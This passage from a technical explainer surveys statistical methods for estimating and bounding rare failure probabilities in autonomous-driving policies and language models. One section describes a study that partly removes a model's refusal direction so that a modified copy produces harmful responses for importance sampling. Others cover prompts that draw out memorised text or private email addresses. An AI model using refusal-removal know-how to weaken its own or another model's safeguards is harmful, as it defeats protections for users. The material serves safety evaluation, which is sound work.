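Arief and colleagues tested both methods on a two-dimensional problem with two failure regions and failure probabilities as low as 4 × 10⁻²⁴. With a single bell curve, the cross-entropy method found only one region. Its estimates were about 50% too low, even though its measured relative error was mostly below 5%. Splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. The cross-entropy method did well with two bell curves, but with a real policy a tester wouldn't know that two were needed.

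An error of a factor of two rarely matters when the probability is that small. The car-following simulation, where nobody knew the true crash probability, gave a more worrying result. The single-curve method and splitting both gave stable estimates, but two other samplers gave higher ones. Arief and colleagues conclude that the two methods with lower estimates missed some of the crashes, which seems likely. A tester who had used only one of those two methods would have had no reason to doubt its stable estimate.

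### Learned controllers

Both search methods work best with a graded score that shows how close a run came to failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied learned policies whose runs were scored only as pass or fail. One policy controlled a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet. The humanoid fell about once in 110,000 runs, and training had taken 300,000 runs. Collecting enough falls to fit a proposal with the cross-entropy method would have taken far longer than training.

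Uesato and colleagues got around this by learning from weaker versions of the same policy. Early in training, the humanoid fell often, and the training records showed which starting conditions had led to falls. The researchers trained a second network on these records to predict the chance of failure from any starting condition. They then drew random starting conditions and ran the finished policy mainly on those the network rated as dangerous.

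The best rule is to sample each starting condition in proportion to its original density times the square root of its failure probability. If two starts are equally common but one is 100 times as likely to end in failure, it gets ten times as many runs. The square root appears because the tester controls only the start of the run and what happens afterwards is partly random. Even a dangerous start therefore usually needs several runs.

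Uesato and colleagues counted how many runs each method needed for its estimate to fall within a factor of three of the true failure probability 95% of the time. For a policy that drove a simulated car, their method needed 750 runs and plain sampling needed 11,000. For the humanoid, their method needed 15,000 runs and plain sampling needed 510,000.

They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy, saved at different points in training. Plain sampling found no failures in 36 of these, so it couldn't rank them. The policy chosen with the new method was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen with plain sampling.

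Uesato and colleagues argue that their sampler must cover all the kinds of failure, because otherwise the likelihood ratios would make its variance very large. This argument is weak on its own because, as the crosswind example shows, the measured variance can stay small even when the true variance is very large. Their comparison with plain sampling, which used 5 million runs for driving and 20 million for the humanoid, is much better evidence. They acknowledge that the method will often give estimates that are too low if the predictor underrates some conditions. They suggest running plain sampling alongside it and using the plain estimate if plain sampling finds several failures, which at most doubles the computation.

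The method also depends on the finished policy failing in much the same ways as its weaker versions. Training may remove the old failures and leave one that never showed up in the records.

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues improved on splitting in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*. Their method replaces the hard levels with a gradual tilt towards failure and uses the slope of the safety score to move samples towards failure. It also trains a network to reshape the space of conditions so that successive stages overlap more, which makes the ratio between them easier to estimate.

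Sinha and colleagues tested the method on two learned policies that drove a simulated racing car using images. Both policies scored about 900 on average, and a run counted as a failure if it scored 150 or less. They also tested a neural-network controller for a small car that has to climb a hill. Other researchers had proved that this controller always succeeds when the car starts from rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a slight random initial speed. The table shows each method's typical error as a percentage of p (the root-mean-square relative error over ten trials).

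| Policy | p | Plain sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First racing policy | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Second racing policy | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |
| Hill-climbing controller | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |

On the hill-climbing task, splitting did worse than plain sampling with the same budget. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to the irregular shape of the failure region, which made it hard for the copies to move around. In a simulated rocket landing, however, splitting reduced the typical error from 105% to 18%.

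In the racing experiment, each simulation took up to a minute, so the reference came from only 2 million plain runs, which would contain about 19 failures of the second policy. Because the reference was so uncertain, Sinha and colleagues reported only how much the estimates varied between trials. A method that missed the same failures in every trial would score well on that measure.

### Harmful responses from language models

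Language models suit importance sampling because anyone with access to a model's weights can compute the exact probability of any response. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives a harmful response to a particular query. It tests five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark and uses a second model to judge which responses are harmful.

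Checking one response per query would have made most of these models look very safe. When Llama-3.1-8B chose the most likely token at each step, the judge found its response harmful for 1.6% of the queries. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 responses to each query, 74% of the queries produced at least one harmful response.

They use a modified copy of the model under test as the proposal distribution. To build it, they compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, and use the difference to find a direction associated with refusing. They partly remove this direction so the copy refuses less often. The copy writes responses, the judge labels them, and each harmful response is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

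This ratio is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the two models multiply quickly over a long response. Angell and colleagues limit the problem in two ways:

- They blend the copy's token probabilities with the original model's.
- They can have the copy write only the first few tokens and the original model write the rest, because tokens from the original have a ratio of exactly 1.

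They choose the strength of the modification, the blend and the switching point with a version of the cross-entropy method, using a tenth of the queries. They then apply the same settings to all the queries.

The blend ensures that the copy can produce any response that the original can, so the estimate is unbiased. But it limits the ratios only loosely. With an even blend over 20 tokens, a ratio could still reach 2²⁰, or about a million. The risk is again that the samples miss a region of failures. For example, if the original sometimes begins with a refusal and then gives harmful help anyway, a copy that rarely refuses might seldom write such responses, and the estimate would usually leave them out.

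In the tests, 1,000 responses from the copy generally gave about the same estimate as 10,000 from the original model. Angell and colleagues report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The reduction was similar when they estimated how often two of the models flattered the user or made up facts, and the advantage was larger for the rarer behaviour.

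These comparisons are only as accurate as the reference, and 10,000 samples are too few to estimate the probability of a rare event precisely. If 10 of the 10,000 responses are harmful, the 95% interval for the true probability runs from 0.00048 to 0.0018. If only one is harmful, the upper bound is more than 90 times the lower bound, as it is whenever only one failure is observed.

Angell and colleagues left out every query for which the reference sample contained no harmful responses, which was 82% of the queries for Olmo-3-7B. This exclusion also distorts the comparison for the remaining queries. A query with a true probability of 0.00001 has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful response in the reference sample. If it does, the query is kept with a reference estimate of at least 0.0001, so a correct estimate will look at least ten times too low.

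So the accuracy tests cover moderately rare responses but not the rarest. One published estimate, for a query to the model Phi-4, is 5 × 10⁻¹². At that rate, a tester would need about 200 billion plain samples to expect one harmful response. The estimate may be right, but 10,000 harmless responses only show, with 95% confidence, that the probability is below 0.0003.

### Why an upward bias is not an upper bound

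*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares a method that tends to overestimate with a less biased one. The overestimating method might seem safe when the danger is underestimation. The test, which follows a design by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, gives random text to a small language model that always outputs its most probable next token. The "failure" is outputting one particular rare token. The failure probabilities lie between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and the reference values come from about 4.3 billion runs.

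Wu and Hilton's own method works on activations, the lists of numbers the model computes just before choosing a token. It collects n of these lists, rescales them and splits each into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder to make n² artificial activations, and estimates how often these would produce the token. The method is quick, but it treats the two parts as independent, and they may not be. Its estimates are usually too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

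Parulekar and Liu's method applies splitting to the same activations. Its estimates are centred closer to the truth but are more scattered, and some are far too low. It takes about 400 seconds per token on the two-layer model, compared with 1.3 seconds for Wu and Hilton's method.

Which method is better depends on the penalty for each kind of error. Parulekar and Liu use an adjustable penalty. On an even-handed setting, an estimate 1,000 times too high costs the same as one 1,000 times too low, about 59. On a setting that punishes underestimates more, the first costs about 6 and the second about 990. (These figures leave out a small adjustment that keeps the penalty finite when an estimate is zero.) The average penalties over eight kinds of input text were as follows, with lower being better:

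| Model | Even-handed: Wu and Hilton | Even-handed: splitting | Underestimates cost more: Wu and Hilton | Underestimates cost more: splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67 | 17 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

Splitting performs better when overestimates and underestimates are penalised equally, while Wu and Hilton's method performs better when underestimates are penalised more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. The first result is less certain than the second. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, the reference value is based on only about four occurrences. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the least reliable reference values, splitting no longer consistently performed better under equal penalties.

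Even so, Wu and Hilton's estimates are not upper bounds. A confidence bound has to hold with a stated probability in each case, and a bias only describes the average over many cases. The penalties show that some of the estimates were far too low. In the setting that penalises underestimates more heavily, the largest possible penalty for an overestimate is 19.7, for reporting a probability of 1 when the true probability is 10⁻⁹. Any average above 20 must therefore include underestimates. The average for Wu and Hilton's method is above 20 in seven of the 24 combinations of model and input text, and in the worst it is about 14,600. The penalty for an estimate that is m times too low is less than m, so at least one estimate in that combination must have been more than 14,000 times too low.

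A method can score well without giving a useful bound. By the same arithmetic, reporting the trivial upper bound of 1 for every token would score between 10.5 and 19.7, which beats both methods on the two-layer and four-layer models.

Repeating the estimate doesn't reveal the problem either. Parulekar and Liu ran their splitting method five times on each of 264 targets. For a typical token, the five estimates differed by about 25% or less, but the errors varied from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 powers of ten. The standard checks on the random moves also looked normal in runs whose estimates were far too low.

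The more likely cause is the distribution the method assumes for the activations. Parulekar and Liu varied this assumption for 12 tokens on the most difficult kind of input. With a bell curve, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low, while none were with a distribution that allows more extreme values. They chose a setting between the two, at which 8% of the estimates were still that far off. They describe the method's output as diagnostic evidence that testers should combine with checks on real inputs.

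## Lower bounds from failures that have been found

A tester can get a sound lower bound on p by adding up the probabilities of known failures, as in the earlier example of two harmful responses. If y₁ to yₘ are distinct, confirmed failures, then L = P(y₁) + … + P(yₘ) is at most p. This holds however the tester found the failures, as long as the probabilities and failure labels are correct.

Computer scientists have long used this principle to check randomised protocols. *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models* (Ábrahám, Becker et al., 2014) gives the example of a claim that a system reaches a bad state with probability at most 0.1. A single bad path rarely refutes such a claim, but a set of bad paths with a total probability above 0.1 does. The usual method lists bad paths from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds the limit.

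*Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Han, Katoen and Damman, 2009) adds the condition that no path in the set may be the beginning of another. If a harmful opening has probability 0.1 and one of its continuations has probability 0.04, the 0.1 already includes the 0.04, so adding them would give a false bound of 0.14.

### Searching the tree of responses

Nazeri and colleagues apply the principle to language models, one prompt at a time. The possible responses form a tree that starts from the empty response and adds one token at each branch. The model assigns a probability to every branch, and the probability of a partial response is the product of the probabilities along its path.

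They assume that a harmful opening stays harmful whatever follows it. This is always true for a forbidden-word check, which they used in six of their seven experiments. Under this assumption, the search can stop at a harmful opening and count its whole probability, which covers every continuation.

The procedure is as follows:

1. The researchers collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt from an unrestricted model. They compare the tested model's average internal activity on the two groups and take the difference as a direction associated with harm.
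2. The program scores each partial response y as P(y) × (b/length + Σ cos θ). Here θ is the angle between the model's activity and the harmful direction, the sum runs over the model's layers, and b is a constant that keeps short responses in play.
3. The program takes the partial response with the highest score and extends it with each of the K most probable next tokens.
4. If an extension is harmful, the program adds its probability to L and abandons that branch. Otherwise the extension joins the list of candidates. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until half the budget is gone.
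5. With the other half, the program takes the best candidates and keeps adding the single most probable token to each, until the response turns harmful or reaches the maximum length of 128 tokens.

Step 5 of the published pseudocode omits a necessary instruction to delete each branch after counting it. Without this instruction, the program could extend the same branch and count it again.

If the harmful direction has little to do with harm, the program finds fewer failures and L is lower, but still sound.

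### Which decoding settings the bound covers

The program uses probabilities computed at a chosen temperature and top-K, which restricts sampling to the model's K most probable tokens. L therefore bounds the model's failure probability under those settings and may not hold under others.

Top-K sampling scales up the probabilities of the tokens it keeps so that they add up to 1. If the ten most probable tokens hold 80% of the probability, each becomes 25% more probable. If that happened at all 128 steps, the probability of the whole response would rise by a factor of about 2.5 trillion. A valid L for top-10 sampling can therefore be far above p for unrestricted sampling.

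*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by leaving the probabilities unscaled. Its tree also drops improbable tokens, but it records the lost probability as "unknown", so the total probability of the harmful branches remains a lower bound for the full distribution.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested a small model on 300 prompts that encouraged toxic answers, and rejected a prompt if the model failed on it more than 10% of the time. The number they could reject depended on the settings, with 52 prompts at temperature 1 and 31 when the model always chose its most probable token. Even two runs at identical settings disagreed on a few prompts, because the serving software returned slightly different probabilities each time, which limits how exact a proof about those probabilities can be.

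### Results with 1,000 tokens

Nazeri and colleagues gave counting and the tree search the same budget of 1,000 generated tokens. In five of their experiments, counting found no failures, so its lower bound was zero. The table shows the ranges over ten combinations of temperature (0.2 to 1.0) and top-K (10 or 20).

| Experiment | Model | U from counting | L from the tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
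| 1 | Phi-4 | 0.247 to 0.284 | 0 to 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 2 | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.038 to 0.052 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.092 to 0.094 | 4 × 10⁻²⁸ to 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.086 to 0.119 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.063 to 0.086 | 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

The upper bounds are high because 1,000 tokens allow very few responses. With half of the 5% error assigned to each end of the interval, n responses with no failures give U = 1 − 0.025^(1/n). A U of 0.264, the most common value in the first experiment, corresponds to 12 responses of about 83 tokens each. The lowest U, 0.038, corresponds to about 95 responses of ten or eleven tokens. The models with a lower U gave shorter answers, so a lower U isn't evidence that a model was safer.

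Even the largest lower bound is about 750 times too small to reject a model at τ = 0.001. At τ = 10⁻⁶, two of the 50 settings would lead to rejection, and at τ = 10⁻⁷, ten would. Thresholds that low could make sense for a response that would do very serious harm, if many people were likely to send the prompt. But certifying a model at τ = 10⁻⁶ by counting would take about three million clean responses to that prompt.

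The other two experiments are more worrying for the method, because counting did find failures in them at the higher temperatures. In one case, about a tenth of the sampled responses were harmful, and counting gave L = 0.027. With the same budget, the tree search gave L = 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, more than 40 trillion times lower. A tester who relied on the search alone would have seen almost no sign that the model failed at least 2.7% of the time.

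This is probably because the model's failures were spread over a huge number of different wordings. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time, with its failures split evenly among 100 million responses. Each of these responses has a probability of 10⁻⁹, so a search that finds 500 of them gives L = 5 × 10⁻⁷. Counting failed runs avoids this problem because every failed run gets the same weight, however improbable its exact wording.

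### Failures concentrated in a few responses

Found failures give much higher lower bounds when a few responses account for most of the probability, as with memorised text. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave models 50 tokens from a text in their training data and counted a run as a failure if the model reproduced the next 50 tokens with at most five edits.

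They used beam search, which keeps the 20 most probable partial responses at each step and discards the rest. They then added up the probabilities of the surviving responses that were close enough to the original. This took about as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, this gave L of about 0.01, which was 89% of an estimate from 10,000 random samples. Twenty random samples contained no failures. With Llama 2 70B, the largest model, 1,606 passages of the novel had lower bounds below a threshold of τ = 0.001 when only exact copies counted, but the search raised them above it. Their new lower bounds averaged 0.086, and the highest was 0.863. A tester using this threshold could reject the model on any of these passages.

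The method works because memorised text must consist mostly of the model's most probable tokens. A 50-token passage with a probability of 0.001 has a geometric mean token probability of about 0.87. It can therefore depart from the most probable token at most nine times, and beam search covers that part of the tree well.

Failures can also be concentrated when responses are short and the prompts encourage failure. Wadhwa and colleagues reran the method of Nazeri and colleagues on 50 prompts for each of two tasks and two models, with responses of at most 32 tokens and a threshold of 0.1. It rejected between 6 and 20 of the 50 prompts. Their own search, which always expands the most probable unfinished response, rejected between 8 and 47 with no more computation. They implemented the earlier method themselves, but gave it the same oracle and the same budget on each prompt.

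So a search guided only by probability did better than one guided partly by signs of harm. This may not hold for much lower thresholds. To reject at τ = 0.1, a search must find failures that make up more than a tenth of all responses, and the most probable branches are an obvious place to look for them. A failure with a probability of one in a million may be easier to find if signs of harm help guide the search.

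The tree of Wadhwa and colleagues also gives a sound upper bound if the tester treats every unresolved branch as a failure. This bound falls slowly. They resolved every branch with a probability above 0.0001, which took more than 4,000 evaluations of the model per prompt, and the unresolved branches still held over 15% of the probability on average.

Lower bounds for single prompts can support a bound for a whole distribution of prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts at random from a set designed to make models reveal private email addresses, and counted how many they could reject at τ = 0.1. For each of five models, they concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in the set make the model reveal an address with probability at least 0.1. The chance that a model reveals an address on a random prompt from the set is therefore at least 0.042, with the same confidence.

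Kapoor and colleagues examined only the first eight tokens of a response and followed at most two branches at each step, for a maximum of 256 openings. They tested four models on 100 harmful requests. Every model's most probable response was safe, but the reported probability of a harmful opening was 0.211 for Mistral 7B, 0.004 for two Qwen models and 0.002 for Llama 3.1 8B.

All of these exceed 0.001, but they are not lower bounds on the probability of a harmful response, because a response that seems to comply at first may still turn into a refusal. When Kapoor and colleagues compared their scores with full responses to 540 attack prompts per model, the rank correlation was between 0.53 and 0.73. The scores can therefore help decide which prompts to test first, but they are too weak as evidence to justify rejection.

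### Continuous simulators

The principle doesn't directly give a lower bound above zero for most simulated cars and robots, because their simulators usually draw disturbances from a continuous range, as in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). In the crosswind example, where the policy fails whenever X is 4 or more, a tester might find a failure at X = 4.2. The chance that X is exactly 4.2 is zero, and so is the total probability of a thousand such failures.

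*Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) uses probability density to describe sequences of disturbances. A failing run has a density, but it can't be meaningfully compared with τ, which is a probability, because the density depends on the units of measurement. If the tester measures wind in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second, the density of the same run drops by a factor of 3.6.

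*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes between searching for any failing run, searching for the most likely failing run, and estimating p. Each search returns a single run, which has probability zero in a continuous simulator, so neither gives a lower bound on p above zero.

To get a positive lower bound, the tester needs a region of failing conditions. If stronger wind never helps the policy, the failure at 4.2 implies failure at every higher value, and L is the probability that X is at least 4.2, or 0.000013. The tester can also establish a region by proving that small changes in the disturbances would not prevent the failure. This works poorly when a run depends on many draws. With 15 independent standard normal draws, a box that allows each to vary by 0.1 in either direction has a probability of at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁷.

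A tester can avoid the need for proof by accepting a confidence bound:

1. The tester uses any search to find a region where the policy seems to fail, and calculates the region's probability under the original distribution.
2. The tester then draws fresh conditions at random from inside the region and runs the policy on them.
3. The Clopper-Pearson method gives a lower bound on the share of the region that fails. Multiplying it by the region's probability gives L.

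Suppose the region has a probability of 0.002 and all of 60 fresh runs from it fail. With 95% confidence, the failure rate in the region is at least 0.05^(1/60), or about 0.95, so L is 0.002 × 0.95 = 0.0019. That is enough to reject the policy at τ = 0.001. Sixty runs from the original distribution would probably have contained no failures.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, show how to find such a region for a simulated car that has to brake behind another. They start with speeds and distances that are safe with strong brakes, then weaken the brakes. They fit a statistical model to test runs to learn which of these conditions now lead to a crash, and draw a simple shape around them. The shape may include some safe conditions, but this does no harm in the procedure above because the fresh runs measure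 what fraction of the conditions inside it fail.

### A lower bound from any unbiased estimate

Importance sampling gives an estimate Z of p that is correct on average and never negative. By Markov's inequality, these two properties are enough for a lower confidence bound. If Z exceeded 20p in more than 5% of tests, those tests alone would raise its average above p, since there are no negative values to offset them. So Z is at most 20p in at least 95% of tests, and Z/20 is a 95% lower confidence bound on p. In general, L = δZ is a lower bound with confidence 1 − δ.

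The bound holds for any number of runs, without an estimate of the variance, and even if the sampling misses most of the failures. However, it is 20 times smaller than the estimate it is based on. Gogate, Bidyuk and Dechter (2012), in *Studies in Lower Bounding Probability of Evidence using the Markov Inequality*, reduce this factor by using several independent estimates. They wanted lower bounds on probabilities that can be smaller than 10⁻²⁰, for which the standard methods would need about 1/p samples, where p is the probability.

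Suppose a tester has k independent estimates. Each exceeds αp with probability at most 1/α, so all k exceed it with probability at most 1/αᵏ. With five estimates, setting this bound to 5% gives α = 20^(1/5), or about 1.82. At 95% confidence, p is therefore at least the smallest of the five estimates divided by 1.82.

Gogate and colleagues also describe bounds based on the product of the estimates. The product of five independent estimates averages p⁵, so it exceeds 20p⁵ at most 5% of the time. Taking fifth roots shows, with 95% confidence, that p is at least the geometric mean of the estimates divided by 1.82. This bound is always at least as high as the one based on the smallest estimate, because the geometric mean is never below the smallest estimate. Both bounds are zero if any estimate is zero.

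In the crosswind example, p is 0.0000317 and the tester samples around X = 4. These are typical bounds from 1,000 runs:

| Method | L (95%) |
|---|---|
| One estimate from 1,000 runs, divided by 20 | 0.0000016 |
| Smallest of five estimates from 200 runs each, divided by 1.82 | 0.000014 |
| Geometric mean of the same five, divided by 1.82 | 0.000017 |

If the policy also fails in strong wind from the other side, p rises to 0.00138, but these additional failures almost never appear in the tester's runs. All three lower bounds remain valid, but p is now at least 80 times as large as each of them.

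The same argument gives no upper bound. For example, an estimate could be a million times p with probability one in a million, and zero otherwise. It is never negative and its average is p, but almost every tester who uses it gets zero, and no multiple of zero is an upper bound on a positive number.

An upper bound requires a limit on how large the likelihood ratios can be. Dietrich and colleagues obtain this limit by drawing some runs from the original distribution. If the limit is W, which is greater than 1, their 95% upper bound after n runs is always at least 8.6W/(n − 1). When no run fails, counting failures gives a tighter bound of 3/n. Their method can give a tighter bound than counting when failures occur, and in the braking test its bound approached the true value faster than the binomial bound did.

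### Screening with found failures

A sound lower bound, unlike a confidence bound, stays valid however long the tester searches. L only rises as the search continues, and there is no error probability δ to divide among tests. The tester can stop as soon as L passes τ, combine failures from several search methods, or screen a hundred candidates without correcting for the number of attempts. The bounds from Markov's inequality do need this correction, because their 5% chance of error applies to each test.

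Rejecting a claim also produces examples of failures. A person can read the responses that contribute most to L and check that the judge labelled them correctly, which matters because one mislabelled response may account for most of the bound. This is easy if a few responses make up most of L, but may be infeasible if many responses each contribute a little. For example, Han and colleagues found that the set of paths needed to refute a claim about a simple network protocol could grow doubly exponentially with the size of the network.

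Nazeri and colleagues suggest using the harmful responses to retrain the model. The developer can then quickly recalculate the probability of each old failure under the new weights. A large drop shows only that the model has become less likely to use those exact words. The model may now express the same content in other ways, so the developer needs a new search and new samples to find out whether p has fallen.

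A directed search that finds no failures is weaker evidence than even twelve random responses without a failure, which give U = 0.264. The search supports no upper bound below 1 unless someone has shown how likely it was to find failures if they existed.

It therefore makes sense to begin a screen with a small batch of random runs, which will catch a policy that fails often in many different ways. A directed search can then look for the rarer failures that the batch would miss. In the experiment where counting gave L = 0.027, a screen run in this order would have rejected the model at τ = 0.001 before the tree search started.

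## Cheaper upper bounds by enclosing the failure region

Known failures can give a lower bound on p, but an upper bound must also account for failures that nobody has found. Showing that p is below τ by counting takes about 3/τ runs without a failure. With an assumption about where the policy can fail, a tester may need far fewer runs, sometimes only one. If that assumption is wrong, the bound can be wrong by a large factor.

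### Why an assumption is needed

If τ is 0.0001, we can divide the test conditions into 10,000 regions, each with probability τ. A policy that always fails in one region and never fails elsewhere has a failure probability of exactly τ, so any U below τ would be wrong.

Each run visits one region, so n runs visit at most n of the 10,000, however the tester chooses the runs. A tester who doesn't know which region is bad will miss it with probability at least 1 − n/10,000. To keep that probability at or below δ = 0.05, the tester needs at least 9,500 runs. In general, the minimum is (1 − δ)/τ.

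A tester can get down to 9,500 runs, about a third of the 29,956 that counting takes, only by knowing that failures fill whole regions. Suppose instead that there are 100 million tiny regions and that any 10,000 of them may be bad. Wherever the tester aims a run, it has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of landing in a bad region, so the minimum rises to about 29,950 runs. If the tester knows nothing about where the policy fails, then, no test can use many fewer runs than ordinary random testing.

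### Mixing ordinary runs with targeted ones

Importance sampling alone gives no upper bound, but a tester can get one by drawing a share α of the runs from the original distribution. Each run then fails with probability at least αp, wherever the failures are, so the chance of n runs without a failure is at most (1 − αp)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence bound of U ≈ 3/(αn).

This bound is valid but looser, by a factor of 1/α, than the bound from counting. With α = 0.1, 10,000 clean runs give U = 0.003, the same bound that the 1,000 or so ordinary runs among them would give on their own.

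If some runs fail, the tester can use their likelihood ratios. Let Z be a run's likelihood ratio if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. Let Z̄ be the average of Z over n runs and V its sample variance. Dietrich and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

p ≤ Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7W ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where W is the largest value that a likelihood ratio can take. Z̄ is the usual importance-sampling estimate. The square root allows for the variation that the tester can see, and the last term allows for large values that may not have turned up yet.

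Mixing keeps W at or below 1/α, as a 10% share of ordinary runs limited the ratios to 10 in the crosswind example. (Dietrich and colleagues use α for the targeted share instead.) The tester must also be able to calculate both densities for every condition sampled. This is easy in a simulator that draws from a bell curve, but for real traffic the original density is an estimate, and its errors carry over into the ratios.

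DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains the method for a wider audience. DNV is a Norwegian company that assesses the safety of ships and industrial systems, and one of its researchers worked on the proof. DNV recommends the method for robots, drones and autonomous vessels. Testers find the region where failures are likely, aim some of the runs at it, then calculate the bound. DNV states that the guarantee holds only if the simulator is realistic enough and the operating distribution is appropriate.

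In one test, Dietrich and colleagues simulated a drone that had to stay between two heights. Their learned region missed some failures, so they aimed only 15% of the runs at it. With a million runs and δ set to one in a million, they got U = 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from counting. The true failure probability was about 0.0137.

But a failure probability above 1% is not rare, and the advantage shrinks as failures get rarer. Suppose τ is 0.0001 and p is half of that. Counting takes about 255,000 runs to give such a policy a 90% chance of passing. With 15% of the runs aimed at the failure region, the formula gives about 207,000, even if the region is known perfectly and every targeted run fails. Nearly all of those runs come from the last term, which covers failures outside the targeted region. The method assumes nothing about where those failures might be, so it can't use fewer runs than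 the minimum derived above.

### Clearing many conditions with one run

Arief and colleagues assume what they call orthogonal monotonicity. A list of numbers describes the conditions of a run, with higher numbers meaning more danger. The assumption is that if the policy fails on one list, it also fails on every list in which each number is at least as high. In symbols, a failure set S is orthogonally monotone if, whenever x is in S and x′ ≥ x in every coordinate, x′ is also in S.

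This makes a safe run much more informative. If the policy does not fail on x, it cannot fail on any list whose numbers are all at or below those of x, because that would imply a failure on x. One safe run therefore rules out failures in a whole box of conditions, and the region outside all these boxes contains the entire failure region.

In the crosswind example, where the policy fails when X is 4 or more, a safe run at 3.9 implies that the policy is also safe at every lower value. U is therefore the probability that X exceeds 3.9, which is 0.000048. This is below τ = 0.0001, so a single run is enough to certify the policy. Under the same assumption, the earlier failed run at 4.2 gave L = 0.000013. The two runs give bounds within a factor of four of each other, with no sampling error. But if the policy also fails in strong wind from the other side, as in the earlier example, the true failure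 probability is 29 times this U.

Before the idea was applied to self-driving cars, *Accelerated Monte Carlo estimation of failure probabilities* (2010) used monotonicity to bound failure probabilities calculated by engineering software.

Boxes work less well when a run depends on many numbers. With 15 independent draws, a safe run in which every draw is at its 99.9th percentile still leaves U = 0.015. Lowering U to 0.0001 with one run would require the policy to stay safe when all 15 draws are about 4.35 standard deviations above average. Testers therefore have to combine many boxes, and the probability in the gaps between them adds up.

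Bousquet (2024), in *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates*, measures this for a formula whose failure probability p is known to be 0.0005. After 200 steps, the gap between the bounds averaged 4% of p with two inputs, 2.7 times p with three and 8.6 times p with four. Even with four inputs, U was at most about 0.005, while 200 ordinary runs without a failure would give an upper bound of 0.015.

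### Deep-PrAE step by step

The method of Arief and colleagues is called Deep-PrAE, short for Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation. It uses a neural network to draw a smoother boundary around the failure region than the boxes do:

1. The tester uses any search method, such as the cross-entropy method, to generate conditions near the edge of failure. The tester runs the policy on each and labels it safe or failed.
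2. The tester trains a small neural network on these labels to score how likely any condition is to cause a failure.
3. The tester sets a cutoff on the score so that every condition below it lies inside the boxes cleared by the safe runs. The conditions at or above the cutoff form the enclosing region.
4. A solver finds the "dominating points" of this region, which are the most likely conditions in each part of it.
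5. The tester samples from an equal mix of bell curves centred on those points and uses likelihood ratios to estimate the probability of the enclosing region. This estimate is the upper bound.

The third step eliminates false negatives, which are failures that the network would otherwise classify as safe. Any ordinary classifier has some, and when failures are rare, even a tiny probability of a false negative could make up most of the failure probability p. With this step, a badly trained network loosens the upper bound but does not invalidate it, provided that the failure region is monotone.

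In the fifth step, the tester only checks whether each sampled condition is inside the enclosing region. This doesn't involve the policy, and the small network does it far faster than a simulator could complete a run.

To find the dominating points, the solver starts with the most likely condition in the region. With the draws scaled to have equal spread, it makes a flat cut through that point, at right angles to the line from the centre of the distribution, and treats everything beyond the cut as covered. It then finds the most likely condition in the uncovered part of the region and repeats the process until the whole region is covered.

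Every likelihood ratio beyond a cut r standard deviations from the centre is at most m·e^(−r²/2), where m is the number of bell curves in the mix. This rules out the huge, unsampled ratios that make an estimate badly wrong when the proposal misses a region. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) shows how to do the search with mixed-integer programming, a standard optimisation technique that handles yes-or-no choices.

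A tester could skip the network and sample directly around the region outside the boxes. But the edge of that region has many corners, each of which may need its own bell curve. Adding bell curves increases m, which raises the limit on the likelihood ratios and makes the estimate noisier.

Because the final step uses random samples, the result is a confidence bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is no less than (1 − ε)p, where the tester chooses ε. Dividing the estimate by 1 − ε therefore gives an upper bound on p with the same confidence. The number of samples needed grows as a power of log(1/p), compared with 1/p for plain sampling.

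Monotonicity also gives a lower bound, because if the policy fails on x, it must also fail on everything more extreme than x. The tester sets the cutoff so that every condition at or above it is at least as extreme as one on which the policy failed in testing, then estimates the probability of this smaller region. Arief and colleagues use this lower bound to show how loose the upper bound might be. Both bounds assume monotonicity, so a narrow gap between them is not evidence that the assumption holds.

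### Tests on a formula and a simulated car

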